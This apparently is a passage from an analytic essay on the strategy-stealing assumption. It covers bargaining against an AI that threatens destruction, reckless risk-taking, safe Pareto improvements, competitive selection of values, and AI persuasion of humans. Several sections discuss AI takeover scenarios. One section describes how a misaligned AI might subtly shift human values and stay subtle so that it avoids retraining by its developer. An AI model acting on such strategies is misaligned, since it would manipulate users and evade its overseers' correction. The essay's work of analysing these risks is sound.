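*Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) shows that if we keep all of Nash's assumptions except symmetry, the possible solutions are exactly those we get by making copies of the players in a symmetric bargain. The exponent of 99 can therefore stand for 99 equal parties or for one party with 99 times the bargaining power, but we can't conclude from this result whether humans deserve that weight.

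Counting the parties won't settle it either, because the AI system can copy itself. If it ran 99 copies and each counted as a party, the human share would fall back to half, and with 9,801 copies it would fall to 1%.

John Harsanyi noticed in 1977 that people can do worse by joining forces in a negotiation, a result known as the joint-bargaining paradox. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example with three people who must agree on how to divide a dollar. One of them values every cent equally. The other two each value a share at its square root, so they care more about getting something than about getting a lot. If all three bargain separately, the Nash solution gives half to the first person and a quarter to each of the others. If the two cautious people choose a single representative with the same preferences, they get a third of the dollar between them instead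 of half.

A united humanity could be in the same position as that representative. Most people would care much more about getting the first half of the future than the second. If they valued shares this way, and an AI system that valued every extra star equally threatened to destroy everything, the Nash solution would give humanity a third of the future instead of half.

One explanation of the Harsanyi paradox is that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, interprets a right to talk as the right to make a proposal, and describes a bargaining procedure in which larger coalitions get to propose more often. In an example where two people bargain with a third, an older method of sharing the gains gives each of the two an expected payoff of about 1.135 alone but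 only 1.125 if they join forces. Under Vidal-Puga's procedure, each expects about 1.167 if they join forces, so the paradox disappears. Imai argues that the members of an ideal coalition could always agree to go on acting individually, so forming one shouldn't force them to accept a worse result.

The right number of parties therefore depends on who can make proposals and block a deal. If an AI system needed the signatures of 99 governments, and each could prevent an agreement, it might be reasonable to count 99. But an AI system that threatened to destroy everything might only want half the world's resources and not care who provided them. If 99 human groups each agreed to hand over about half of what they owned and one then refused, the refusal wouldn't block the deal, because the other 98 would much rather make up the difference, each giving about 1% more than it had already agreed to,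 than let everyone die. For this kind of threat, it seems more realistic to treat humanity as one party, and counting it as 99 wouldn't restore its share.

### Risks that only one side would take

Some strategies are advantageous but might destroy everything, a problem Christiano called recklessness. An AI system that didn't mind the risk of ruin could use dangerous technologies or make commitments that might end in disaster, while a more cautious party would have to avoid both.

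Suppose a new technology doubles its owner's resources each time it is used, but each use also has a 1% chance of killing everyone and destroying everything. If an AI system starts with 1% of the world's resources and uses the technology seven times, while humans never use it, the AI system will end up with about 56% if the world survives. The total chance of disaster is only about 7%.

Humans could keep their share by using the technology too. But in the symmetry argument, each of the 99 human groups copies the AI system separately. If all 100 parties used the technology once, with independent risks, the chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a disaster would make the humans' 99% share worthless. Humans would do better to use the technology once for all their resources together, if it worked on that scale. Even then, matching the AI system seven times would raise the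 total chance of disaster to about 13%.

Even parties with the same attitude to risk may disagree about whether to use such a technology. Suppose both care only about their expected share. After allowing for the chance of disaster, using the technology once raises the AI system's expected share from 1% to about 1.96%. If humans were the only ones to use it, their expected share would fall from 99% to about 98.5%, because they already have nearly everything and the possible gain is small compared with what they could lose in a disaster.

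Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big problem overall, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. If so, a world that can protect itself from people who want to destroy it should have less to fear from careless people. Wei Dai pointed out that some humans do want to kill everyone, for example to eliminate suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who wanted a barren universe would have an advantage, and thought this might deserve to be a separate problem on his list. Such people wouldn't need lasting power, because they could get what they wanted from a single successful act.

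His argument is reassuring about accidents only if the same safeguards work against both kinds of danger. Checking who can buy dangerous materials may stop a terrorist but not a respected company that runs a profitable process with a 1% chance of disaster. Far more companies may be willing to take that chance than there are people who want everyone dead. Carlsmith also mentions that less reflective agents could gain an advantage even by making mistakes. An agent that ignores a risk it would consider unacceptable if it stopped to think might get ahead of those that did stop.

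Vacuum decay is a more extreme case, raised in a reply to Carlsmith's talk. Some physicists have suggested that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If a small region fell into a more stable one, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether anyone could cause this deliberately. According to the reply, if someone could, an agent with very few resources could destroy everything unless there was adequate policing everywhere, because controlling 99% of the galaxy wouldn't prevent somebody from setting off the process in the other 1%.

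The same reply warned that a race to launch space probes could make this harder to prevent. People who wanted to think first would be at a disadvantage, and settlements might spread faster than any safeguards. Carlsmith notes that these dangerous technologies may require the same sort of top-down control as harmful competition, which he finds frightening because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Humans would have to weigh that danger against the small chance that someone would destroy everything, before knowing whether the technology was possible.

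### Copying the way of thinking

Xu's remedy is for humans to copy the AI system's "cognitive strategies", the patterns of thought that allowed it to find a clever way to kill everyone, rather than its sequence of actions. Humans could then use the same patterns to find something that would increase their own power. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that an aligned AI system would look for strategies using the same procedure as its rival.

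The remedy works well if the same skills are useful to both sides. An AI system that understood diseases well enough to plan a plague would presumably be good at biology in general, and humans with the same ability could develop vaccines. Similarly, humans who were good at finding weaknesses in computer networks could use that skill to secure their own. If vaccines were cheap enough, the AI system's plan would fail even though humans had never planned anything similar.

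But equally good thinking doesn't guarantee equally good options. The goat farmer could learn to think exactly as the rice grower does, by looking for the cheapest way to make the valley suit his business. The rice grower only has to open an existing gate, while the goat farmer's best option might be to build a million-dollar embankment. The goat farmer would then be much worse off, even though both men reasoned perfectly.

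Hubinger's test has the same limitation. An AI system could score 20 bits both for making paperclips and for protecting humans, meaning its plan for each goal is in roughly the best millionth of possible plans. But the best millionth of plans for making paperclips might include seizing the world, while the best millionth for protecting humans might only delay such a takeover by a year.

An AI system's threat to destroy everything is the clearest case in which humans have no equivalent act. Even if they copied all the thinking that led to the threat and built an identical device, the disagreement point would still be zero for both sides. Copying that thinking could improve the humans' disagreement point if it helped them discover the device in time to disable it, or find a way to survive its use. Otherwise, more intelligence would restore their bargaining position only if it helped them make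 a convincing commitment not to give in.

Copying a way of thinking can also come too late to help. Humans with the same ability might not work out how to stop a surprise attack until an hour after it had succeeded. Copying is therefore most useful if humans do it early and apply it to the AI system's likely plans before the system can carry them out.

### Making threats less destructive

Even if humans can't prevent threats, they may be able to make failed negotiations less disastrous. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is studying "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how parties bargain that make all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

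The Center gives an example of how conflict could start even if nobody wants it. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and only then discover that the other has done the same. Each could have promised to back down if their demands clashed. But the other might have exploited that promise by demanding more, so both might prefer to make demands they can't withdraw.

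In another example, two AI systems are negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands 50% of the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. These demands add up to 130%, so the talks fail and the device goes off. With a safe Pareto improvement, both systems would make the same demands, but they would also agree that if the talks failed, each would try to take over without using doomsday devices. One of them might still lose badly, but both would have a better chance than if the device were certain to destroy them.

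The parties could go further and replace a real war with a simulated one, then honour the result. The Center mentions single combat as a historical precedent but says there are important differences. Suppose humans and an AI system would normally agree to an even split, but talks fail 10% of the time and everything is lost. Each side then expects 45%. If they settled failed talks with a simulated war that each had an even chance of winning, each would expect 50%. Humans would gain five percentage points but still be 49 points below the 99% they started with.

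Safe Pareto improvements of this kind are designed to leave bargaining power unchanged, because neither side would agree to one that weakened its position. They can prevent the destruction of everything, but the AI system keeps what it gains by threatening it.

Another method uses a "surrogate goal". Suppose an orchard owner worries that a rival will threaten to burn her trees unless she pays him. To deal with such threats, she hires an agent who cares slightly more about a painting of the orchard than about the trees. The rival only wants money, so he threatens the painting instead. He earns as much as before if the agent gives in as often as the owner would have, but if the agent refuses and he carries out his threat, the owner loses only a painting.

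A person can't simply decide to care more about a painting than about her livelihood, but developers might be able to build an AI representative that does. Humans could then let it handle threats against them, but those humans would have to trust it completely, and the other side would have to be able to check that its strange preference was real.

Parties may still refuse a change that would benefit everyone. A negotiator who knows that failed talks won't lead to disaster may demand more, just as an insured driver may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk is investigating two conditions that might prevent this. The first is that a party makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. The second is that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. A party that always demands 60% meets the first condition,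 but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known this.

The two sides might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over which to use. The Center cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that can avoid these problems. It guarantees that no party will do worse than if it had fully accepted the others' demands. In the standard case, humans facing a demand for half of everything would be sure of getting at least the other half. But the result assumes that the parties commit independently and that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments. Humans can't let others inspect their minds, so they would probably have to negotiate through AI systems.

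The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that someone could accidentally make this impossible. For example, as a precaution against misalignment, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center's researchers have also found current AI models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about these methods, although they call this evidence anecdotal.

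Replacing a real war with a simulated one depends on both sides wanting to avoid destruction. A paperclip maximiser would rather lose a simulated war than a real one that left no metal for paperclips. An AI system built to leave the universe barren would have no reason to accept the simulation, because a real war would give it what it wanted.

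## Do some values make power easier to gather or to use?

To copy an AI system's strategy, humans must also be willing to follow it. A shopkeeper may be able to save every penny and lie to her customers, but she would rather take an occasional holiday, and she thinks lying is wrong. A rival with the same shop and skills but without these values could end up richer. Values also affect how much power is worth to whoever has it. Half of the world's resources would satisfy some goals almost completely and leave others only half achieved.

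### Spending and saving

People care about many things besides the long-run future. In Christiano's example of this problem, the AI system puts everything it has into influencing the future, while humans put in only a tenth of what they have. In the standard case, the AI system would invest its 1% and humans would invest 9.9%, so its share of everything invested would be

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2%.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic argument. Suppose savers own a tenth of human wealth and invest all of it for the far future, while spenders own the rest and use it up. Once the spenders have nothing left, the savers still have about ten times as much as the AI system. They save as much of their income as it does and can copy its investments, so its share of total wealth should stay at about 9%. A majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers. If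 a government moved half of everyone's savings, including the AI system's, into a fund that humans controlled, the AI system's share would fall to 4.6%.

But a one-time advantage can still be very large. If only a thousandth of human wealth belonged to savers, the AI system would end up with about 91% of everything invested. If every human instead spent nine-tenths of their income, the AI system's advantage would keep growing, as in the earlier example of living costs. In that case, if both sides earned 10% a year and the AI system reinvested everything, it would catch up with the humans after about 54 years.

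Wei Dai thought Christiano's answer was "too glib". If people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long-run future, then losing influence over it even once could deprive them of much of what they really wanted. He also doubted that the loss would happen only once, because people's wishes are often inconsistent over time. For example, a woman might plan every January to start saving next year, and spend half of what she has in the meantime. After five years she would have about 3% of what she would have had without spending, although she never meant to do it more than once. Christiano replied that he did worry about people not understanding or caring about the long-run future, and about AI giving them new ways to ruin it.

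### Work without play

The same problem can arise even if every competitor started out human. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people who have transferred their minds to computers and can copy themselves at will. Some remain what he calls eudaemonic agents, who are conscious and do some things purely for enjoyment, such as joking, dancing and playing games. Others give up leisure and work all the time. Some also replace parts of their minds with hired modules that do arithmetic or make decisions more efficiently, until perhaps nothing conscious is left. The eudaemonic agents have enough resources to keep up their pastimes, but their rivals use equivalent resources for growth.

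Even a modest taste for leisure could greatly reduce a group's share of wealth over time. Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 10% a year, but the eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of their income on enjoyment, so their wealth grows by only 8% a year. Their share of the total falls from half to about 14% after 100 years, and to about 1% after 250.

The eudaemonic agents in this example would survive and even get richer, so they would lose power only relative to their rivals. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to something worthwhile. He also doubts that the eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever against much more powerful neighbours.

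Play can be useful as a signal: people throw lavish parties partly to show that they are rich, much as a peacock's tail shows that he is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom doubts that play will stay useful in this way. A bank already learns more from a customer's statements than from his expensive watch, and future minds might let an auditor inspect them directly, which would take fewer resources than a party. He doesn't predict that those who only work will outcompete those who also play, but he argues that past progress gives us little reason to be confident that they won't.

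A way of life can spread without being better for the people who live it. Assadi discusses a historical example, the rise of agriculture, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Probably few people would have chosen this result, and nobody was in a position to choose it.

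Many countries today survive despite keeping practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, which may make competitive pressures look weaker than they are. Assadi suggests that this freedom could be temporary. Average wealth is now far above subsistence, and technology changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out inefficient practices. If growth and invention eventually slowed, competition would have much more time to do so.

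### Competition that agreement can't fix

In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In one, competition makes everyone worse off, as when two rivals arm against each other. Nobody wants the waste to continue, so Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology for making commitments will help avoid many such problems.

Competition may also favour one set of values over another, and here agreement may be impossible. Carlsmith's main example is "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, with no further use for them. In a race to settle the universe, burning an entire galaxy might get you to the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't want to burn galaxies, because it needs the metal, and neither would people who wanted to live there, so the two could agree to slow down. An agent with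 locust-like values would refuse, because it wants to burn galaxies anyway. If it also liked building weapons, no treaty could end an arms race with it.

This problem would remain even if aligning an AI system had no downside. A perfectly aligned system would still refuse to burn galaxies if the people it served wanted to keep them intact.

It isn't clear how likely locust-like agents are. Carlsmith admits that the example is a bit of a cheat, since he can search all possible sets of values for an opponent that might beat good values. Real competitors may be less extreme. He also doubts that we can rank competitors on a single scale, because a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land. But he sees some pressure toward locust-like values. If growing faster helps agents survive, those that come to value growth for its own sake may gradually replace those that want it only for some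 other purpose.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete, goals have an advantage if they lead naturally to more intelligence and more options. It concludes that any final winner would be the pursuit of intelligence itself, rather than human morality or making paperclips. This is consistent with the view that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, since a goal can be possible without being likely to spread.

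But competition selects agents for what they do, regardless of why they do it. An agent that wants happiness might behave exactly like a locust until the competition ends and then stop, in which case selection could do little to remove it.

### Can happiness wait?

Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 by comparing two imaginary civilisations that spread through an empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start using resources for happiness.

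The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry very little extra information. Both civilisations would send self-copying probes, which would already need an enormous store of technical and astronomical information. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that store and slow each probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random events, such as collisions with meteorites, would affect their progress far more.

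The universe is expanding, and probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, so the race has to end. This tiny difference may therefore never become decisive, as it eventually would in an infinite universe. The Eudaimonians could also protect their instructions with error-correcting codes, which would make harmful mutations much rarer than in animals. They might burn some resources early on, when a little more speed could win many more galaxies. As the universe filled up, they would have less reason to do so, and none to burn the last places they settled.

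Robin Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that held a large part of the original frontier, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. One reply was that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind because they enjoy themselves during the competition, while Shulman's Eudaimonians wait until it is over. So the two arguments are compatible. A party is at a disadvantage if it must satisfy its values during the competition, but at almost none if it can do so afterward. Uploaded workers might fail to wait because nobody can tell them when the competition will end.

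Shulman's civilisations also start from different places, so each has a head start in some directions, but humans and a misaligned AI system might both start from Earth. If their probes were equally fast, whoever left first would reach every galaxy first. At close to the speed of light, a hundredth of a light-year takes less than four days to cross, so the Eudaimonians could make up for their heavier probes by leaving a week early. A civilisation that spent 50 years deciding what it wanted before launching anything would lose far more than one that carried extra instructions. This is one way neglecting reflection could be an advantage, as Carlsmith feared.

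Shulman's probes would partly solve this problem too. Their makers could instruct them to obey orders sent later, so people could launch now and think afterwards, if they trusted the probes to wait. They would still risk concluding later that they shouldn't have launched at all, with no way to call back probes already ahead of any message.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised another objection to deciding later. Some decisions may have to be made early in an agent's thinking, rather than by a particular date. For example, a negotiator might do better to fix her demands before she learns what the other side has committed to, because afterwards she may have to give way. If so, thinking hard for years during a race could itself be harmful. Lukas Finnveden answered that only thinking about such bargains should matter, so research on cooling computers would do no damage. If the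 race taught an AI system too much about bargaining, people could later replace it with one that hadn't learned from the race.

### Moral limits on means

An agent can't postpone following a rule against lying until it has gathered power, because the rule applies to what it says in the meantime. Christiano recognised that an agent without scruples about how it gets resources could pull ahead of one that has them. He thought strong scruples would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority could agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He guessed, though not confidently, that the overall effect would be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves.

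Some strategies might be unacceptable only because of their side effects. Wei Dai suggested that the fastest way to gain resources might be to run a great many computer programs that suffer. Humans with aligned AI systems could copy this, but many would find it monstrous. A misaligned system might even cause suffering on purpose, so that people who cared about suffering couldn't copy its strategy. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear whether this was possible.

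Here humans can lose whether or not they copy. Suppose copying would let them keep 99% of the future, but they would consider the suffering as bad as losing 30% of it. Copying would then be worth as much to them as keeping 69%. If refusing would let them keep 80%, they should refuse, even though they would lose 19 percentage points more of the future to a rival that doesn't care about the suffering.

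Carlsmith has a similar worry about politics, that some harsher system might be stronger than free societies. People often infer that freedom is competitive because free societies have done well over the past hundred years, but he thinks a hundred years is a small sample of what is possible. But scruples are a disadvantage only against rivals that lack them. As he told a questioner, an agent with bad values could also have moral limits, and they might hold it back just as much.

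### What a share is worth

How much a party loses when its share of resources falls depends on how much it values additional resources. The table shows how much of the best outcome three kinds of party would each achieve with a given share of the world's resources, if they used that share perfectly.

| Share of all resources | Wants grow in proportion to resources | Easily satisfied | Wants a connected whole |
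|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50.5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 25% |
| 91% | 91% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.99% | 98% |

Someone who wants as many happy people as possible might belong in the first column of results, since half the stars could support half as many people. The first 1% of the stars gives the easily satisfied party about half of everything it could want. Its figures follow 1.01x/(x + 0.01), where *x* is its share of the stars. The last party wants every inhabited star to trade with every other, and the number of pairs of stars grows with the square of its share.

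Half of all resources is therefore worth half of the best possible future to a party that wants as many happy people as possible, and 99% of it to a party that is easily satisfied. In the savings example, the human share of invested resources falls from 99% to about 91%. The first party then loses 8 percentage points of the best possible future's value, and the second loses about a tenth of a point. Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed about whether a one-time loss matters, and the answer depends partly on which of these parties humans resemble.

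Dai also noticed that people used the phrase "strategy-stealing assumption" for two claims, and suggested giving them separate names. Christiano's original claim is only about how much flexible influence humans can get. The stronger claim is that this influence would also lead to an acceptable outcome. If humans started with half the world's resources and kept half, they would have lost no influence. The easily satisfied party would be delighted, but the party that wanted a connected whole would have lost three-quarters of what it hoped for.

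All of these figures assume that each party uses its resources perfectly. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that this is a demanding assumption. It calls a moral view easygoing if the view ranks a wide range of futures close to the best one, and fussy if it ranks only a narrow range that high. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to state a plausible easygoing view, although many people would probably take the easygoing view that a large, free and prosperous civilisation is about as good as things can get. It concludes that a society would probably have to aim deliberately at a near-best future to reach one.

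On a fussy view, how humans use their power could matter more than how much they have. Suppose the best use of a star is a hundred times as valuable as an ordinary, pleasant one. Humans who put 99% of the stars to ordinary use would achieve 0.99% of the value of the best possible future. Someone who put just 1% of the stars to their best use would achieve slightly more, 1%.

The beings who live in the future could make a similar difference. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If such beings got a thousand times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources, and had 1% of the resources, they would have about 91% of all well-being, though this wouldn't give them power over anyone. It would greatly change what humans could achieve with their own 99%. People who wanted as much well-being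 as possible, whoever had it, could create super-beneficiaries themselves and achieve far more than people who cared only about human lives.

Shulman and Bostrom note that super-beneficiaries, beings that benefit far more than humans do from the same resources, could make the world more valuable from an impartial point of view but also make ordinary moral rules much more demanding for humans. A rule that resources should go to whoever benefits most from them is fairly mild when everyone has similar needs, but it might require humans to give up nearly everything to super-beneficiaries. People who followed that rule would give their power away willingly, without anyone having to outcompete them.

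*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two cases. In the first, one mind enjoys life a thousand times as much as a person does on the same resources. In the second, a thousand minds each enjoy life about as much as a person does, each using a thousandth of the resources. Total enjoyment is the same, but the thousand minds could have a thousand votes or a thousand claims to fair treatment. An egalitarian moral view might therefore treat the two cases very differently.

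### Limits on competition

If some values have a lasting advantage and the agents that hold them won't agree to restrain themselves, the only general remedy Carlsmith sees is to prevent or limit the competition. People could ban the creation of agents with locust-like values, or stop such agents from becoming powerful. People could also limit space settlement, reproduction, technological progress or weapons build-up.

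Bostrom had concluded that prevention alone would never be enough. Some people alive today would happily give up leisure to get ahead, and new traits can emerge as minds learn, change and combine. Stopping every such change might require a society where nobody could experiment. He preferred to change the rewards, for instance by taxing agents that only work and subsidising those that also play. In the earlier example, agents who enjoyed themselves grew by 8% a year and their rivals by 10%. A 10% tax on the rivals' income, paid to the agents who enjoyed themselves while the two groups were equally wealthy, would make both grow by 9%.

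In theory, people who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them without a tax. Bostrom gives several reasons why this might fail. Eudaemonic agents' values might change over time, and powerful rivals might steal from them or win favours from governments. A million people might also want such lives to exist in the far future, but each might leave the others to pay.

A country that imposed the tax alone would fall behind the others. Bostrom therefore argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a dictatorship.

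This frightens Carlsmith. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who support central control usually picture their favourite version of it, but they may get a much worse one, such as a totalitarian system or something like an old guild that protects its members from anyone who might do the job better. Central control might also fail at its main task, because competition goes on within systems as well as between them. Even limits that worked could be dangerous, since a civilisation that had restrained itself might later meet aliens that hadn't, though Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

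The case for limits also depends on how bad unlimited competition would be. Carlsmith thinks people may imagine it as bleaker than it would be. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might be conscious. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it. He tentatively concludes that the best futures require substantial control over competition, at least when locust-like values are involved, despite the dangers. When a questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that his view wasn't far from that.

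Central control might not be necessary if defence were much easier than attack. Assadi names three conditions that could each let humanity choose its future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each community ignore its competitors. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three are missing. That minimum would be 12.5% if each condition had a 50% chance of being met, given that the ones before it were not. Assadi also warns that trying to stop competition might be hopeless, or might increase other risks.

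One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space. Attackers would have to send their forces across enormous distances, so whoever reached a star first might be able to hold it with a small part of its resources. On that estimate, leaving locusts alone would mean losing about 20% of the value of the future on average. The same commenter conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, which would make defence require far more resources. Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident defenders will win in space, and that their confidence amazes him.

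## Is human power preserved if AI systems change what humans want?

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI systems every week, and those conversations may change what people want. Comparisons of power usually miss such changes because they treat each side's goals as fixed and measure how well it can achieve them. An AI system, or whoever controls it, could decide what humans ask for even while humans keep 99% of the world's resources and get everything they ask for.

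Suppose the AI system in the standard case persuades the owners of a tenth of human wealth to care only about making paperclips. Humans still hold 99% of all resources, and the system has taken nothing from them. But 10.9% of all resources now go toward its goal, counting the 9.9% held by the people it persuaded and its own 1%.

One party can have power over another by winning an open dispute or by keeping the issue off the agenda. In the 1970s, the political theorist Steven Lukes added a third way, which is to shape what the other party wants so that no dispute arises. To explain what people lose when this happens, he appealed to their "real interests", roughly what they would want if they could form their wishes independently. Critics objected that anyone could then overrule a person by claiming to know her real interests better than she does.

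Measures of power can easily miss the loss when an AI system changes what someone wants. Nora wants to be a sailor and has a 50% chance of succeeding if she tries. She would be certain to succeed at running a bakery, but doesn't want to until an AI system talks her into it. If we measure her power by her chance of getting what she currently wants, it has risen from 50% to 100%. If we average over both goals, it is 75% before and after, because her options haven't changed. POWER would stay the same for a similar reason, as would Heitzig and Potham's measure, as long as the list of goals didn't change. The loss appears only if we keep measuring her chance of becoming a sailor, which falls because she no longer tries.

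Dahl's measure registers the change. If the conversation raised the chance that Nora would open a bakery from 5% to 95%, the system had a power of 0.9 over her choice. But a friend who truthfully told her that the local shipping company was about to close might score 0.9 too, and we wouldn't usually say he had taken anything from her.

### Drift, manipulation and unequal arguments

Three of the possible failures on Christiano's list involve changes in values. The first is drift between generations, which can happen without anyone steering it. His example is a sixteenth-century noble, who could leave his heirs land and money but couldn't make them want what he wanted. If each generation kept 90% of the previous one's values, only about 35% of the original values would remain after ten generations, while an AI system that copied its goal exactly would still have all of it.

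A noble whose descendants abandon his views about peasants has lost influence, but it isn't obvious that humanity has, because the descendants may have heard better arguments. Aligned AI systems could hold people's wealth for whatever purposes the owners chose. This would limit the effects of later changes in values, but it would also preserve the owners' mistakes.

A rival can also deliberately change a particular person's goals. If she has an aligned AI system, this redirects the system too while leaving it aligned, so the rival doesn't have to hack it or hurt her. Christiano points out that people could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. But people who would willingly isolate themselves from a physical danger might find it much harder to give up contact with other humans.

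A system might resist such an attack if it served what its user would want on reflection, rather than what she says today. In the comments on his post, Christiano called an idealised process of reflection the best mechanism we can hope to find for capturing someone's actual preferences. But he allowed that any particular process could fail, for instance by producing a selfish person whose values oppose the present user's. Another commenter noted that people would probably disagree with their reflective selves about many things, so a system that followed their reflective views would often make them unhappy. A user in this position might be unable to tell whether her system was protecting her from manipulation or manipulating her.

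Finally, some values may be easier to argue for than others, even if everyone argues equally well. Suppose two campaigners each speak to 1,000 people. One wants a shorter working week and persuades 200 of them, while the other wants everyone to collect stamps and persuades 20. The stamp collector can copy her rival's voice, slides and jokes, but her cause will still be less appealing. If she also copies the message, she will only win supporters for a shorter working week. She could hire nine more speakers to win 200 supporters of her own, but that would cost ten times as much as her rival spent.

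This difference might favour humans, since it should be easier to convince people that children ought to be healthy than that the Earth ought to become paperclips. But an AI system might do well by promoting something that people find attractive and that also serves its own goal.

### Changing values in the open

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that an AI system with unusual values might do better by spreading them a little at a time. Many people who worry about misaligned AI instead expect it to hide its goals until it can seize power. Grace's example is a system that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with this pattern for a popular cause, or invent a slang word for the pattern. If it talked to billions of people a day, it could also take its values for granted in conversation or imply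 that the elite shared them.

Grace guesses that, for any AI system that is at least as powerful as she is but can't take over the world, these methods are more promising than waiting. She also doubts that complete control is disproportionately valuable, because taking over 1% of the world might give a system something like 1% of the future in expectation. If she is right, AI systems may be less likely to scheme in secret, but they might make powerful attempts to change human values long before they could take over. At worst, people could lose everything they now value. Grace isn't sure the result would be bad, and says she hasn't thought the idea through. For example, if people enjoy talking to each other and an AI system gradually changes the symbols they use to suit its tastes, both sides might gain.

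A reader of *Partial value takeover without world takeover* replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that whether an AI system could fit into a liberal society may depend on how "grabby" its values are. A system content with a few striped flags could fit in, but one that wanted everybody to spend all their time making stripes could not.

A system's choice between persuasion and takeover also depends on its odds of success. If it achieves its goals in proportion to the resources it controls, a guaranteed 1% of the future is better than a 0.5% chance of all of it, but worse than a 5% chance. A system might therefore prefer persuasion while it is weak and secrecy once a takeover becomes feasible. Open persuasion could also lead its developer to retrain it, so it would have a reason to be subtle. Some of Grace's suggestions, such as quietly taking a value for granted, would be hard to notice.

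Her argument works best for surface preferences. She accepts that people may have kept the same deep values throughout history while their tastes changed from opera to rock and roll. Getting people to put stripes on their flags is much easier than getting them to stop caring about their children.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated it again. The experimenters didn't tell them which kind of persuader they had. Half of the conversations lasted 14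 minutes or less. The table shows the average effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

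Most of the human persuaders had good reason to try hard. In every group except the random members of the public, the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Few people get such good information about a rival's strategy. But the coaching raised their effect by only about 1 point, which could easily have been chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

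The debaters knew the strategy but couldn't carry it out. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the experimenters made the AI systems write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

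Humans could match this advantage by using their own AI persuaders to promote whatever values they wanted. But if both sides had equally prolific systems, the outcome would depend more on which side's values were easier to argue for, and humans can't copy that kind of advantage.

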